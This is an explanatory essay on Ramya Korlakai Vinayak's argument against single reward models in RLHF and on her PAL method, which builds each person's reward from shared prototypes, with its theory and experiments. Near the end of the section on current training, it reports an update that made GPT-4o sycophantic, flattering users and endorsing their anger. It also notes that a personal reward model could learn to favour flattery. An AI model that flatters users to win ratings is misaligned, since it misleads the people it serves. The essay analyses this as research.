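# Ramya Korlakai Vinayak's case against a single reward model in RLHF

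## Why Vinayak objects to a single reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people like. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns from their answers to predict which output they will prefer, and developers then train the first model to score well on those predictions. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have used RLHF to turn models trained on internet text into usable assistants. But the people who compare outputs do not all want the same thing. A field of research called pluralistic alignment studies how AI systems should serve people whose values and views differ.

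Ramya Korlakai Vinayak, a machine learning researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, studies how to draw reliable conclusions from data that people produce. Her papers since 2022 include several on learning many people's preferences from their answers to comparison questions. She thinks it is a mistake to assume that one set of preferences will do for everybody. To replace that assumption, she built PAL with Daiwei Chen, Yi Chen, Aniket Rege and Zhi Wang. PAL learns a reward for each person from parts that everyone shares.

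### How preference training works

Developers start with a model already trained on large amounts of text and usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers. They then show a person two outputs for the same prompt and ask which is better. Each judgment is a pairwise comparison, and training requires many of them.

The next step turns the answers into scores. A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an output and returns a number, the reward r. To connect rewards with choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry–Luce (BTL) model, a formula from the statistics of the 1950s. It gives the probability that a person prefers output A to output B:

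P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Developers adjust the network until the formula assigns the highest possible probability to the choices people made.

The last step trains the policy, meaning the model itself, seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs. The policy writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty of strength β holds the policy close to the reference model, the version from which this step began, because the reward model's scores become unreliable for outputs unlike those that people compared. The policy that best balances reward against penalty has a simple form:

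policy(output) ∝ reference(output) × exp(r(output) / β)

With a large β the policy stays near the reference model. With a small β the reward dominates.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not use a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula above gives the reward of an output as β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the BTL formula because it is the same for both outputs, so developers can train the policy directly on the comparisons. DPO still implicitly relies on the BTL model, as Chen, Rege and colleagues observed in *PAL* (2024), and so makes the same assumption about people.

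### The argument

Vinayak and her co-authors set out their objection in that 2024 preprint and again in the conference version, *PAL* by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025). As premises and a conclusion, it goes like this:

1. Training on human preferences means training on the preferences of particular people, so one has to ask whose they are.
2. The BTL model assumes one true ranking of the outputs and treats every answer that departs from it as noise.
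3. People differ from one another systematically, in ways that random error does not explain.
4. A single reward function is therefore the wrong model of a population, and more data of the same kind will only estimate the wrong thing more precisely.

The problem comes from sharing one score across all people, not from the BTL formula itself. Chen and colleagues place BTL in a wider family of models, in which the probability of a choice depends on the difference between two scores. The ideal point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950, belongs to the same family. It represents a person's taste as a point in a space of outputs and predicts that the person will choose the nearer of two outputs. If everyone has the same ideal point, this model also has one true ranking. PAL therefore keeps a formula of this type but lets the score vary from person to person.

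The two papers support the claim that people differ systematically with earlier research on aesthetic taste, political culture and opinion around the world. Chen and colleagues add that human preferences don't fit simple categories, "especially on subjective aspects". When two people disagree about a sum, at least one of them has made a mistake, so it is sensible to treat the disagreement as noise. The argument against a single reward model applies to tone, length, style, politics and morals, and its practical importance depends on how much of a model's work involves them.

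Vinayak objects to assuming that everyone has the same preferences, but she doesn't want to treat preferences as completely individual either. Chen and colleagues point out that a wholly separate model for each person would need a lot of data from that person, and developers would learn nothing from it about anyone else. People also resemble each other, through education, culture and much else.

### Ten people and two summaries

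Suppose ten people compare a long and a short summary of the same text. Seven always choose the long one and three the short one. These numbers are invented, but Chen and colleagues test PAL on a similar dataset, in which a majority prefers longer summaries and a minority prefers shorter ones.

When the BTL formula is fitted to these answers, it must give the long summary a probability of 0.7, which requires a reward gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. This probability describes the group exactly but is wrong for every member, because seven people always choose the long summary and three never do. A single ranking can match at most about 70% of the answers, by placing the long summary first, while a model that accounted for each person's taste would match them all.

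A million more answers from the same population would leave the gap at 0.85. In a different group of ten people, everyone might waver, each choosing the long summary seven times out of ten. Their pooled answers would look just like the first group's, although their disagreement really is noise. To tell the two groups apart, developers need a record of who gave which answer over several comparisons, and a model that can use that information.

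*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) traces part of the problem to the responses people are asked to compare, which are so similar that people can't express a preference for anything different. On such datasets, standard methods, from prompting to reinforcement learning, failed to learn differing preferences. When the researchers chose more varied responses, the same methods got better at learning the preferences at either end of the value scales they studied. This supports Vinayak's view that more of the usual data will not help. It also means that part of the problem lies outside the reward model, and that modeling individual people better would not fix that part.

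So far the example covers only prediction, but the summaries people receive depend on the policy. Suppose the reference model produces long and short summaries equally often. At β = 1, the trained policy writes long summaries 70% of the time, the same share as in the comparisons. At β = 0.1, the formula divides the reward gap by 0.1, which raises the odds of a long summary to about 4,800 to 1. The three people who like short summaries will almost never see one. DPO produces the same policy when fitted fully to the same answers with the same β.

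The two faults call for different remedies. The reward model mispredicts the minority's preferences before anyone has trained a policy. The policy's failure ever to serve the minority comes later, and its severity depends on β. A developer could reduce it by raising β back to 1, but the policy would then produce short summaries at random, and seven in ten of them would go to people who wanted long ones. On average, people would get the summary they prefer 58% of the time, against 70% under a policy that always writes long ones. If everybody must get the same treatment, favouring the majority pleases more people, so the case against it has to rest on fairness to the minority.

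Knowing each person's taste removes the dilemma if a developer acts on it. PAL is a reward model, so it directly addresses the misprediction. To change what the three people receive, a developer must still train a policy on the personal rewards or, with less work, generate several outputs and show each user the one that scores highest for them. Chen and colleagues mention both options but focus on reward modelling.

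### Choosing the axes in advance

Some developers already train on more than one reward. They might collect one set of comparisons about helpfulness and another about harmlessness, fit a reward to each, and then trade the two off. Vinayak's second objection is that this approach is top-down, because the system designer decides how many dimensions of preference there are and what they are. Chen and colleagues make this objection to a range of methods, including those in Taylor Sorensen and colleagues' roadmap for pluralistic alignment, and argue that real preferences are more complex than such dimensions. PAL is meant to learn the differences "from the ground up", using the comparisons themselves.

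The summaries illustrate her point. A designer who trains for helpfulness and harmlessness does not measure length separately. Both summaries are harmless, and asking which is more helpful only hides the disagreement, because one group finds detail helpful and the other brevity.

Even so, the designers of a method that learns from the ground up have to choose who makes the comparisons, which outputs those people see and what instructions they get. For PAL, they also have to set the number of typical preferences from which it builds each person's reward, although accuracy on held-out data can guide that choice. Named axes also have an advantage over learned ones, because people can read the word "harmlessness" and argue about what it should cover.

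There is another reason to keep some of the designers' axes. *Position* (2026) endorses the pluralist critique of training toward a single target, but calls for a minimum set of non-negotiable objectives that comes first, and accepts that this rules out a vast array of preferences people hold. Vinayak's objection is convincing when the designers' axes are meant to describe what people want, but much weaker when they set limits on what a system should do for anyone.

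### Overlooked or marginalized

Other critics of the single reward model use harsher language than Vinayak does. In the papers on PAL, Vinayak and coauthors criticize existing methods for "overlooking the diversity inherent in human values" and write that rigid rubrics, the written instructions that tell annotators how to choose, "wash away heterogeneity". Their objections are that the model fits its data badly and that the data hide what people think. Shapira, Xiong and Singh write in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* that a single reward model compresses people's judgments into a "majoritarian compromise", and that optimizing for it can "marginalize minority perspectives". Kate Larson warns in *Who decides what AI values* that a one-size-fits-all model can silence minority voices.

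A single reward model overlooks diversity if it predicts some people's preferences badly. To show that it marginalizes a minority, one must also show what the trained policy gives them, and that the loss falls on people with some claim to better treatment. Three people who prefer short summaries are a minority only in number. Vinayak does care about the social question. UW–Madison's profile of her reports that she stresses the importance of representing people from different demographic backgrounds in data, and quotes her on the danger that algorithms will amplify old biases. But the argument in the papers on PAL is statistical and doesn't depend on anyone being oppressed.

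Vinayak's public position has barely changed since 2024. In her abstract for *Towards Pluralistic Alignment*, at Stanford in November 2024, she asked whose preferences and values developers are aligning models to, and described current approaches as "severely limited" by an assumption of uniformity. She repeated the question and the criticism in her abstract for *Sample-Efficient Personalized Reward Models for Pluralistic Alignment*, at the University of Texas at Austin in October 2025, though she now criticized "prominent" approaches and promised foundations for learning "heterogeneous" rather than "diverse" preferences. Her abstract for *Sample-Efficient Personalizable Preference Learning*, at Georgia Tech in spring 2026, is almost word for word the same as the 2025 one. Speakers do reuse their abstracts, but she has evidently seen no need to withdraw or sharpen the claim.

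### How far the picture fits current training

Vinayak's account still has support as a general description of the field. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, an October 2026 survey, finds that alignment often merges differing judgments into one preferred response or one reward signal. But training methods have changed, and "one reward model" is now too simple a description of what the leading laboratories use.

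OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with reward signals from many sources. These signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave. Anthropic has moved further from plain RLHF. According to its *Teaching Claude why*, the vast majority of alignment training for the Claude 4 models still used standard RLHF data from chats. Anthropic has since added documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the values and character it intends for the model, chat data that demonstrate those values, and more varied training environments. *Claude's constitution* describes its own role in training as crucial, and Anthropic says the post-training of Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, aimed for behaviour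 in line with the constitution. Developers can also use AI feedback, in which a model replaces the annotator and judges outputs against written principles.

A developer who adds up scores for correctness, safety and popularity with one set of weights still gets one number for each output, and so one ranking. The scores measure different qualities of the output, not different people's preferences. Vinayak's objection does not apply to scores that never depended on taste, such as the correctness of a calculation. Where taste matters, using the same weights for everyone repeats the assumption she criticizes.

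A better reply on the laboratories' behalf is that a reward model scores an output for a given prompt. One reward function can therefore rank the short summary first for a user who writes "keep it short" and the long one first for everybody else. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) relies on this kind of steering. Within safety limits, users can change the model's default tone, depth, format and even point of view. Differences that people put into words therefore don't require a separate reward for each person. Vinayak's argument still applies to differences that people show in their choices but never state, and to the default for everyone who doesn't ask for something else.

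Written specifications also make her complaint about top-down design more relevant than it was in 2024. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, organizes the company's guidance around five values that OpenAI chose, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. The company accepts much of her premise, writing that models often work where there is no one morally correct answer "upon which everyone can agree". But it concludes that because people disagree, the rules should be public so that people can debate and revise them.

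In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained partly on a new reward signal, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT. The model became markedly sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The company judged that this and other changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Those ratings came from all users together, so the episode doesn't show how personal rewards would behave. But a reward model fitted to one person's ratings could learn to favor flattery as readily as short summaries.

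## PAL: a reward for each person, built from shared parts

PAL is a compromise between a single reward for everybody and a separate model for each person. Separate models would take too much data and would not help predict a new person's preferences. In PAL, everyone shares a learned measure of how similar outputs are and a set of K typical preferences, called prototypes. For each person, PAL learns only K weights, which describe the person as a mixture of the prototypes. The weights sum to one, so with two prototypes a single number describes each person.

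### Ideal points and distances

PAL builds on Coombs's ideal point model, in which people tend to choose whichever of two outputs lies nearer to their ideal point. The more the two distances differ, the easier and less noisy the choice. Chen and colleagues note on their project page that political scientists use the model for voters and legislators. The model suits tastes that peak at some point, such as a preference for summaries of about a hundred words over shorter or longer ones. Once a developer knows someone's ideal point, they can rank new outputs for that person just by measuring each output's distance from it.

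The space comes from a foundation model, a large model already trained on general data. It turns each text or image into a list of D numbers, called an embedding. Chen and colleagues consider it a strong assumption that ordinary distance between embeddings matches people's sense of similarity.

*One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper that Vinayak co-wrote, supports this doubt. It used data from 48 people who had compared pairs of 37 colours. Each colour was described by its lightness and its positions between red and green and between blue and yellow. Colour scientists designed this space so that colours the same distance apart look equally different. Even so, a model that used those distances unchanged predicted people's choices markedly worse than one that learned how much weight to give each feature, which gave lightness the most. PAL therefore learns the distance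 as well as the tastes.

### PAL-A: a fixed ideal point

In PAL-A, person i has an ideal point a_i, which is a weighted average of the prototypes p_1 to p_K. No weight is negative.

a_i = w_i1 p_1 + … + w_iK p_K

r_i(x; c) = ‖f(x; c) − f(a_i)‖²

P(i prefers A to B) = h(r_i(B; c) − r_i(A; c))

Here x is an output and c is the prompt. The function f, usually a small neural network on top of the foundation model, maps embeddings to a new space where ordinary distance should match human judgments of similarity. The function h turns the difference between two scores into a probability. It can be the logistic curve of the BTL model or any other increasing curve that gives 50% when the scores are equal.

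In ordinary RLHF a higher reward is better, but in PAL-A r is a squared distance, so a smaller r is better. Chen and colleagues note in a footnote to the preprint that r could instead be thought of as a cost. To train a policy on these scores, a developer has to reverse their sign.

Suppose only the length of a summary matters and f leaves positions unchanged. One prototype sits at 0.2, for short summaries, and the other at 0.9, for long ones. A person with weights of 0.25 and 0.75 has an ideal point at 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.725. The squared distances from that point to summaries at 0.4 and 0.8 are about 0.106 and 0.006, so PAL-A predicts that this person will choose the longer one. For someone whose ideal point is 0.2, the squared distances are 0.04 and 0.36, so PAL-A predicts that they will choose the shorter one.

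The function f also determines how confident the predictions are. With the logistic curve, the first person's gap of 0.1 gives the longer summary a probability of only 52.5%. If f stretched the line tenfold, the gap would become 10 and the probability would exceed 99.9%.

### PAL-B: an ideal that depends on the prompt

A PAL-A ideal point stays the same for every prompt, but someone may want a brief answer to a factual question and a long bedtime story. In PAL-B, each prototype is a function g_k that takes a prompt and returns a direction in the learned space.

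z_i(c) = w_i1 g_1(c) + … + w_iK g_K(c)

r_i(x; c) = ⟨f(x), z_i(c)⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when two directions are similar and negative when they are opposed. Chen and colleagues put this score into the same choice formula as before, so a smaller r is again better. The preferred output therefore points away from z_i(c), which is odd for a measure of similarity. This does no harm, because training can reverse all the prototype directions, but anyone who wants to read z_i(c) as the person's ideal direction must reverse it too.

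The same mix of prototypes can also mean different things in the two versions. In PAL-A, equal weights on "short" and "long" describe a person who likes medium-length summaries. In PAL-B, if the two directions are exactly opposed, equal weights cancel out, and the model predicts that the person doesn't care about length. Chen and colleagues recommend PAL-B as the default because PAL-A can take more engineering effort to work well.

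### Training, and fitting a newcomer

Each training example records who answered, the prompt, the two outputs and the choice. The algorithm starts with random values for f, the prototypes and everyone's weights, and then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a random batch of comparisons from different people.
2. Work out each person's ideal from the current prototypes and that person's current weights.
3. Compute r for both outputs in each comparison.
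4. Compute a loss, which is high when the output that the person chose has the larger r.
5. Adjust f, the prototypes and the weights to reduce the loss.

The softmax function keeps the weights positive and makes them sum to one. Every answer helps adjust the shared parts and the weights of the person who gave it, but not anyone else's weights. The learning rate controls the size of each adjustment. In their work on summaries, Chen and colleagues set it 50 times higher for the weights than for the small networks so that training would try different mixtures of the prototypes.

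When a newcomer arrives, the developer freezes f and the prototypes and fits only that person's weights. A few answers can narrow the possible weights considerably. In the example, a newcomer who prefers the summary at 0.8 to the one at 0.4 must have an ideal point above the midpoint, 0.6, and so a weight above 0.57 on the long prototype. If the same person prefers 0.6 to 1.0, the ideal point is below 0.8 and the weight is below 0.86. Real answers contain errors, so in practice the developer needs more of them to estimate the weights.

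Before a newcomer answers any questions, the developer can use the average of the seen users. If seven people are at the long prototype and three are at the short one, that average is 0.69. A newcomer who likes short summaries will at first get predictions that suit the majority, much as under a single reward model.

### How many answers each person must give

Vinayak's earlier theory papers explain why PAL restricts people to mixtures of prototypes. The model in those papers is simpler: each person's ideal point can lie anywhere, and everyone shares a Mahalanobis distance, which can weight features differently and account for how they interact. PAL-A uses this distance when f is linear. Specifying the distance takes D(D + 1)/2 numbers, and each ideal point takes another D.

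With 1,000 dimensions, learning both the ideal point and the distance from one person means finding 501,500 unknowns. That would take at least as many answers, even if each one gave the exact difference between two outputs' distances from the ideal point. Austin Xu and Mark Davenport had proposed an algorithm for the one-person problem in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons* (2020). Canal and colleagues used many people's answers to learn a shared distance. With 10,000 people, each has to give only about 1,050 answers, 1,000 for their own ideal point and 50 towards the distance. For ordinary, noisy choices between two outputs, they proved that the number of answers needed per person grows in the same way, as D + D²/N, where D is the number of dimensions and N is the number of people.

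In their colour data, a shared distance predicted choices slightly better than separate ones when each person had answered fewer than about 20 questions, but separate distances did better after many questions. People's sense of similarity therefore also differs somewhat from person to person, so PAL's assumption that it is shared makes most sense when data are scarce.

A thousand answers is still far more than most users would give. Wang, So and Vinayak (2024) showed in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* that, in general, adding more people can't make up for getting fewer answers from each. For almost any set of items, if each person gives D answers or fewer, even infinitely many people reveal nothing about the shared distance. This is because each new person adds D unknown coordinates, and for any candidate distance, some choice of those coordinates explains all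 of that person's answers.

Wang and colleagues found a way around this when the items fall into groups that each vary in only a few directions, say r. Slightly more than r answers per person can then be enough to learn the distance within a group, and with enough groups, these results can be combined to recover the full distance. In a simulation with 10 dimensions and 80 groups that each varied along a single line, two noisy answers per person were enough to recover the distance well. But the method recovers only the distance, which everyone shares. Personalization depends on knowing each person's own ideal point, which remains unknown with far fewer than D answers per person.

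PAL restricts the people instead of the items. If every ideal point is a mixture of K prototypes, a new person adds only K − 1 unknowns, and any further answers can help to determine the shared parts. Chen and colleagues prove two theorems about what this saves. Both concern how much worse the learned model predicts new choices than the best possible model with K prototypes. For N seen users who each give m answers, this shortfall is, with high probability and leaving out constants and logarithms, at most

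√((D² + KD + KN) / (Nm))

The numerator is roughly the number of unknowns (D² for the distance, KD for the prototypes and KN for the weights), and the denominator is the number of answers. Once N reaches about D², the expression reduces to √(K/m), so the number of answers needed per person grows with K but no longer with D. With 1,000 dimensions, five prototypes and a million people, there are about 6 unknowns per person, compared with about 1,000 if ideal points can lie anywhere.

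For unseen users, the bound on the shortfall is

√((D² + DK²) / N) + √(K/m)

The term with N shrinks only as more people join the training data, because it reflects how well the shared parts suit people outside that data. The term √(K/m) shrinks as the newcomer answers more questions, and the number of answers needed again grows with K.

The theorems cover PAL-A with a linear f and assume that the outputs in each comparison are random points on a sphere. In practice, f is usually nonlinear, and two outputs for the same prompt tend to resemble each other. The theorems also describe the model that best fits the training answers, which training may not find.

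The condition on N is the hardest to meet. With 1,000 dimensions, it requires about a million people, but the summary data Chen and colleagues trained on came from ten annotators, who each made roughly 2,100 comparisons. For ten people and two prototypes, the formula gives about 100,000 unknowns per person. The theorems therefore can't explain why PAL predicts those annotators' choices well. A likelier reason is that the foundation model already places similar texts near each other, so f has much less to learn.

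The theorems also don't show that K prototypes describe people well. The bounds are lowest when K = 1, which is the single reward model. Vinayak objected that more data would only make that model estimate the wrong thing more precisely, and the same is true of PAL if K is too small.

### People whom the prototypes miss

Weighted averages of the prototypes fill the region between them. This region, called the convex hull, is a line segment for two prototypes and a triangle for three. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL will not generalize to new users who fall outside it. In the summary example, PAL can place a person with an ideal point of 1.2 no higher than 0.9, the position of the long prototype. Offered summaries at 0.9 and 1.3, this person will choose the longer one, but PAL-A will predict the shorter one, no matter how many of their answers it learns from.

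The number of prototypes also limits how people can differ. With two prototypes, PAL describes a person's whole taste with one number. If the long prototype is also formal, PAL can't represent someone who likes long, informal summaries.

Chen and colleagues use simulations with three true prototypes to show what happens when K is too small. In one, each of 100 simulated people belonged to one of three groups and answered 100 questions. With K = 1, the learned prototype was near the centre of the three true ones, and accuracy on new pairs was 72.2%. With K = 2, one learned prototype was close to one group, while the other was roughly midway between the remaining two. Accuracy rose to 84.0%, and it reached 91.3% with K = 3. In another simulation, people were mixtures of the three true prototypes. With K = 2, the learned prototypes were close to two of the true ones, leaving the third without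 a match.

Vinayak's original complaint applies here on a smaller scale, because PAL assigns the two merged groups an ideal that neither holds and treats the disagreement between them as noise. The overall accuracy doesn't show how poorly PAL predicts these groups' answers. If the group with its own prototype got predictions as good as those with K = 3, the other two would average only about 80%. The simulated groups were about equal in size, but real groups may differ. Since the loss adds up errors over all answers, neglecting the group that supplied the fewest answers raises it least. That group may well be a minority whom a single reward model would also have served badly.

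A developer can't avoid the problem by choosing a large K. Every extra prototype adds a weight for each person, and Chen and colleagues found in their simulations that learning diverse preferences can reduce accuracy when people give too few answers. They suggest adding prototypes over time as new kinds of users arrive, but leave this to future work.

The suggestion is sensible but harder to carry out than fitting a newcomer's weights. The developer would first have to notice that the existing prototypes fit someone badly, but after a dozen answers, a person outside the hull can look just like a person inside it who answers carelessly. Adding a prototype also means learning D coordinates in PAL-A, or a whole function in PAL-B, which is far more than one newcomer's answers can determine. The developer would need several similar newcomers, and would have to recognize them as similar, before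 having a prototype that describes them.

The shared function f may need to change as well. If nobody in the training data cared about humour, f could have learned to discard it, and no new prototype in that space would recover it. Adding prototypes could work for a sizeable group that the training data missed, provided the developer also retrains f where necessary. It offers little to a person with unusual tastes that few others share. If that person answers enough questions, it is better to drop the mixture and fit a separate ideal point, as in the model of Canal and colleagues.

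## What the experiments show about real and simulated disagreement

PAL has beaten a single reward model by a wide margin only when researchers built the disagreement into the data. On people's own answers, Chen and colleagues found almost no benefit from extra prototypes, and PAL has performed modestly or poorly in independent tests. Chen and colleagues think the usual datasets lose most of the disagreement before training begins. It is also possible that people largely agree on the questions in those datasets.

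### Tests with simulated disagreement

The largest gain comes from a test on summaries of Reddit posts. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Xinyu Li and colleagues (2024) took the ten annotators with the most comparisons in an existing dataset and split them into a majority and a minority. They replaced the annotators' answers so that the majority preferred the longer summary in each pair and the minority preferred the shorter. Their method, P-DPO, is a personalized form of DPO that learns a general description of a user and an adjustment for each person.

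Chen and colleagues compared PAL with DPO and P-DPO on these data. PAL-B-Large is a version of PAL-B that also trains the underlying foundation model.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy on seen users | Accuracy on unseen users |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.7 billion | 58.91% | 55.37% |
| P-DPO, five clusters | 6.7 billion | 91.12% | 54.55% |
| PAL-B-Large, one prototype | 352 million | 59.96% | – |
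| PAL-B-Large, two prototypes | 352 million | 92.82% | 91.63% |

Adding a second prototype to an otherwise identical model raises its accuracy by 33 points, so a single reward loses a great deal of accuracy on these data. P-DPO recovers nearly as much for seen users, so PAL's advantage there is mainly its smaller size. According to the abstract, PAL has 100 times fewer parameters, but 352 million is only about 19 times fewer than 6.7 billion. A version of PAL that trains only 2.4 million parameters is much smaller, but it scored 79.54%.

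The unseen users were 31 other annotators. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 70% of them to prefer long summaries and the rest short ones. PAL used ten answers from each newcomer to fit that person's weights. P-DPO treats every newcomer as the general user, and DPO has no personal component. The 36-point gap therefore reflects the value of those ten answers.

The newcomers' preferences were also easy to learn. They had the same two tastes as the people in the training data, and the prototypes covered both. With two prototypes, PAL had to learn just one number for each newcomer. Raising the number of answers from ten to 100 improved accuracy only from 91.63% to 91.97%.

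Average accuracy also doesn't show whose preferences the model predicts less accurately. Li and colleagues prove that a single reward model's predictions are further from the minority's preferences than from the majority's, and that the error for the minority grows as the majority gets larger. In the earlier example of seven people who like long summaries and three who like short ones, the predicted probability is off by 0.3 for each of the seven and by 0.7 for each of the three. If nine of the ten liked long summaries, the errors would be 0.1 and 0.9.

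For images, Chen and colleagues made a dataset called Pick-a-Filter from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of users' choices between two AI-generated images for the same text prompt. They divided 234 Pick-a-Pic users into two equal groups and assigned one group to prefer blue tones and the other red. They kept the users' original choices but tinted either the chosen image in the group's favourite colour or the rejected image in the other colour. When they tinted as many pairs as possible, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices and a single reward model 75.4%. In a tinted pair, the colour and the user's group were enough to identify the chosen image.

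In the 2024 preprint, Chen and colleagues checked that PAL had learned about more than colour. On pairs without a filter, it still did better than CLIP-H, a general image model that scored about 65%.

They also simulated users with an assigned interest, such as art or mathematics, who agreed only with statements that matched that interest. Given enough answers, PAL's accuracy for users seen in training approached 100% as the number of prototypes approached the number of interests.

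These tests show that PAL can find strong, consistent disagreement between a few groups, but not how much a single reward model loses in practice, because the researchers chose how much disagreement to build in.

### Tests on people's own answers

On the original Pick-a-Pic choices, PAL scored 70.51% and PickScore, a leading reward model for images, scored 68.04%. The 7,804 test pairs do not overlap with PickScore's training data. But pluralism can't explain the gain, because Chen and colleagues ran PAL with a single prototype, which gives everyone the same reward. On the test set of the dataset's first version, PickScore did better, scoring 71.85% to PAL's 71.13%.

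The result does support the claim that PAL is efficient. It trained about 6 million parameters on top of a frozen image model, while PickScore has nearly a billion.

The preprint contains a more direct test of whether real annotators differ. Chen and colleagues trained PAL-A on the Reddit comparisons of the ten most active annotators, and accuracy on seen users was 59.28% with one prototype, 59.66% with five and 59.51% with ten. Their appendix describes how Li and colleagues filtered these data but mentions no relabelling, so the answers appear to be the annotators' own. On a fuller version of the dataset, overall accuracy stayed between 61.25% and 61.45% as the number of prototypes varied from one to ten.

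Extra prototypes add at most 0.4 points on the annotators' own answers, compared with 33 points on the artificial ones. A shortage of answers per person is unlikely to explain the small gain, because each of the ten annotators had made at least 1,000 comparisons in the relabelled version of the data.

These results don't establish that the ten annotators agreed, however, because the two experiments used very different models. The preprint's PAL-A trained a small network of about 594,000 parameters on top of a frozen text model. In the later test with relabelled answers, a similarly small PAL-A with two prototypes scored only 52.91%, although the two groups had opposite tastes. With a different text model, it reached 72.99%. A small PAL-A can therefore fail to detect even complete disagreement. A fair test would train PAL-B-Large on the original answers with one prototype and then with several,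 but the conference paper uses that model only on the relabelled answers.

### Rubrics and the selection of annotators

Chen and colleagues blame the data. Annotators who follow a strict rubric pick the output that fits it, even if they might prefer another. The annotators for the Reddit dataset, which Nisan Stiennon and colleagues published in 2020, followed such a rubric. Stiennon's team measured each annotator's performance by agreement with the team's own answers and periodically dismissed those who fell short. As a result, a small number of people who shared the researchers' criteria supplied most of the comparisons. For ImageReward, another reward model for images, agreement with researchers was a criterion for hiring annotators.

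Agreement in the resulting data can be very high. Pick-a-Pic's training set contains 12,487 image pairs that more than one user judged, and the users disagreed on only 701 of them, or 5.6%. The validation and test sets contain another 2,714 such pairs with no disagreement. At the training set's rate, users would have disagreed on about 150 of them. The difference is too large to be chance, so the process of assembling those two sets probably removed some disagreement.

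This explanation is plausible, but nearly everyone may also prefer an image that matches the prompt to one that doesn't, or an accurate summary to a misleading one. If so, annotators would agree without a rubric, and a single reward model would serve them well. Under either explanation, extra prototypes should not help on these datasets.

An experiment could tell them apart. Researchers would give many people the same pairs, show the rubric to a randomly chosen half and dismiss nobody for disagreeing. If Chen and colleagues are right, people without the rubric should disagree much more often. Researchers would also have to ask some people the same question twice, because any extra disagreement could come from carelessness.

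*When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) separates disagreement between people from each person's own consistency, and counts a preference as highly divergent when at least 30% of users depart from the majority. Personalization can improve on the accuracy of a shared reward model, but only up to the limit set by people's own inconsistency. Suppose everyone picks their usual favourite in a pair 90% of the time. When asked again, they will repeat their earlier choice on 82% of pairs (0.9² + 0.1²), and no model can predict their choices with more than 90% accuracy. If a shared reward model is already 70% accurate, personalization can add at most 20 percentage points.

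Researchers can check existing datasets more easily by shuffling the annotators' names among the answers and training PAL again. If annotators differ in lasting ways, extra prototypes should help more with the true names than with the shuffled ones.

### Real annotators with fewer constraints

More recent studies have deliberately looked for disagreement. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, written mostly by researchers at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. The researchers hand-picked three of the four to express contrasting values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning, or a balance between them. In every country, people's choices spread widely around the middle.

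Some of that spread is noise. Each person's position on a scale is an average over only about seven prompts, so random choices would also have produced some spread. The researchers also selected the responses to bring out differences in values, so the survey shows what people prefer when they have a real choice, not how often ordinary responses divide them.

When the researchers sampled four responses from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values. Asking the model for four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%. Ordinary sampling could therefore hide disagreement even when no rubric does, because people seldom have the option of choosing a response with traditional values. However, in the team's experiment on learning from more varied responses, an AI judge rather than people supplied the preferences.

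The same team released a dataset, Community Alignment, that is much better suited to testing PAL than the Reddit summaries are. It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people, with a median of 67 per person, and at least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts. PRISM, an important predecessor that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, includes 1,500 people from many countries. But the median person made only 19 comparisons, and only one person answered each prompt, so researchers can't see whether two people disagree about the same responses.

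In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, a paper for the AAAI 2026 conference, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured disagreement directly by asking 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's responses to gender-related prompts. They chose a model without safety filtering so that many responses would be objectionable. Each person rated five responses on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. People who rated the same response disagreed in 85.3% of cases.

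That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because about three people rated each response and any difference on the scale counted as disagreement. Three people answering at random would disagree 96% of the time.

The differences between groups are better evidence for Vinayak's premise that people differ systematically, because they are not random error. After allowing for age, country and other characteristics, Ali and colleagues found that men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated responses 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did, and conservatives rated them 27% higher than liberals did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they probably refer to the odds of a higher rating, not to points on the scale.

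Demographic groups account for only part of the disagreement. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity within each group, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.44. If the remaining disagreement reflects taste, one reward model per group would still misjudge many people's preferences, and PAL's approach of learning from individual choices makes more sense than sorting people by demographics. But no one rated the same response twice, so the study can't separate taste from inconsistency.

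Ali and colleagues then used the ratings to fine-tune seven models. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's verdict for each response. Part of the benefit may come from more data, since there were 5,475 individual toxicity ratings for 1,761 responses. The result suggests that developers lose useful information when they reduce several ratings to one, even if they want a single policy. It isn't evidence for personal rewards, because each fine-tuned model behaves the same way towards everyone.

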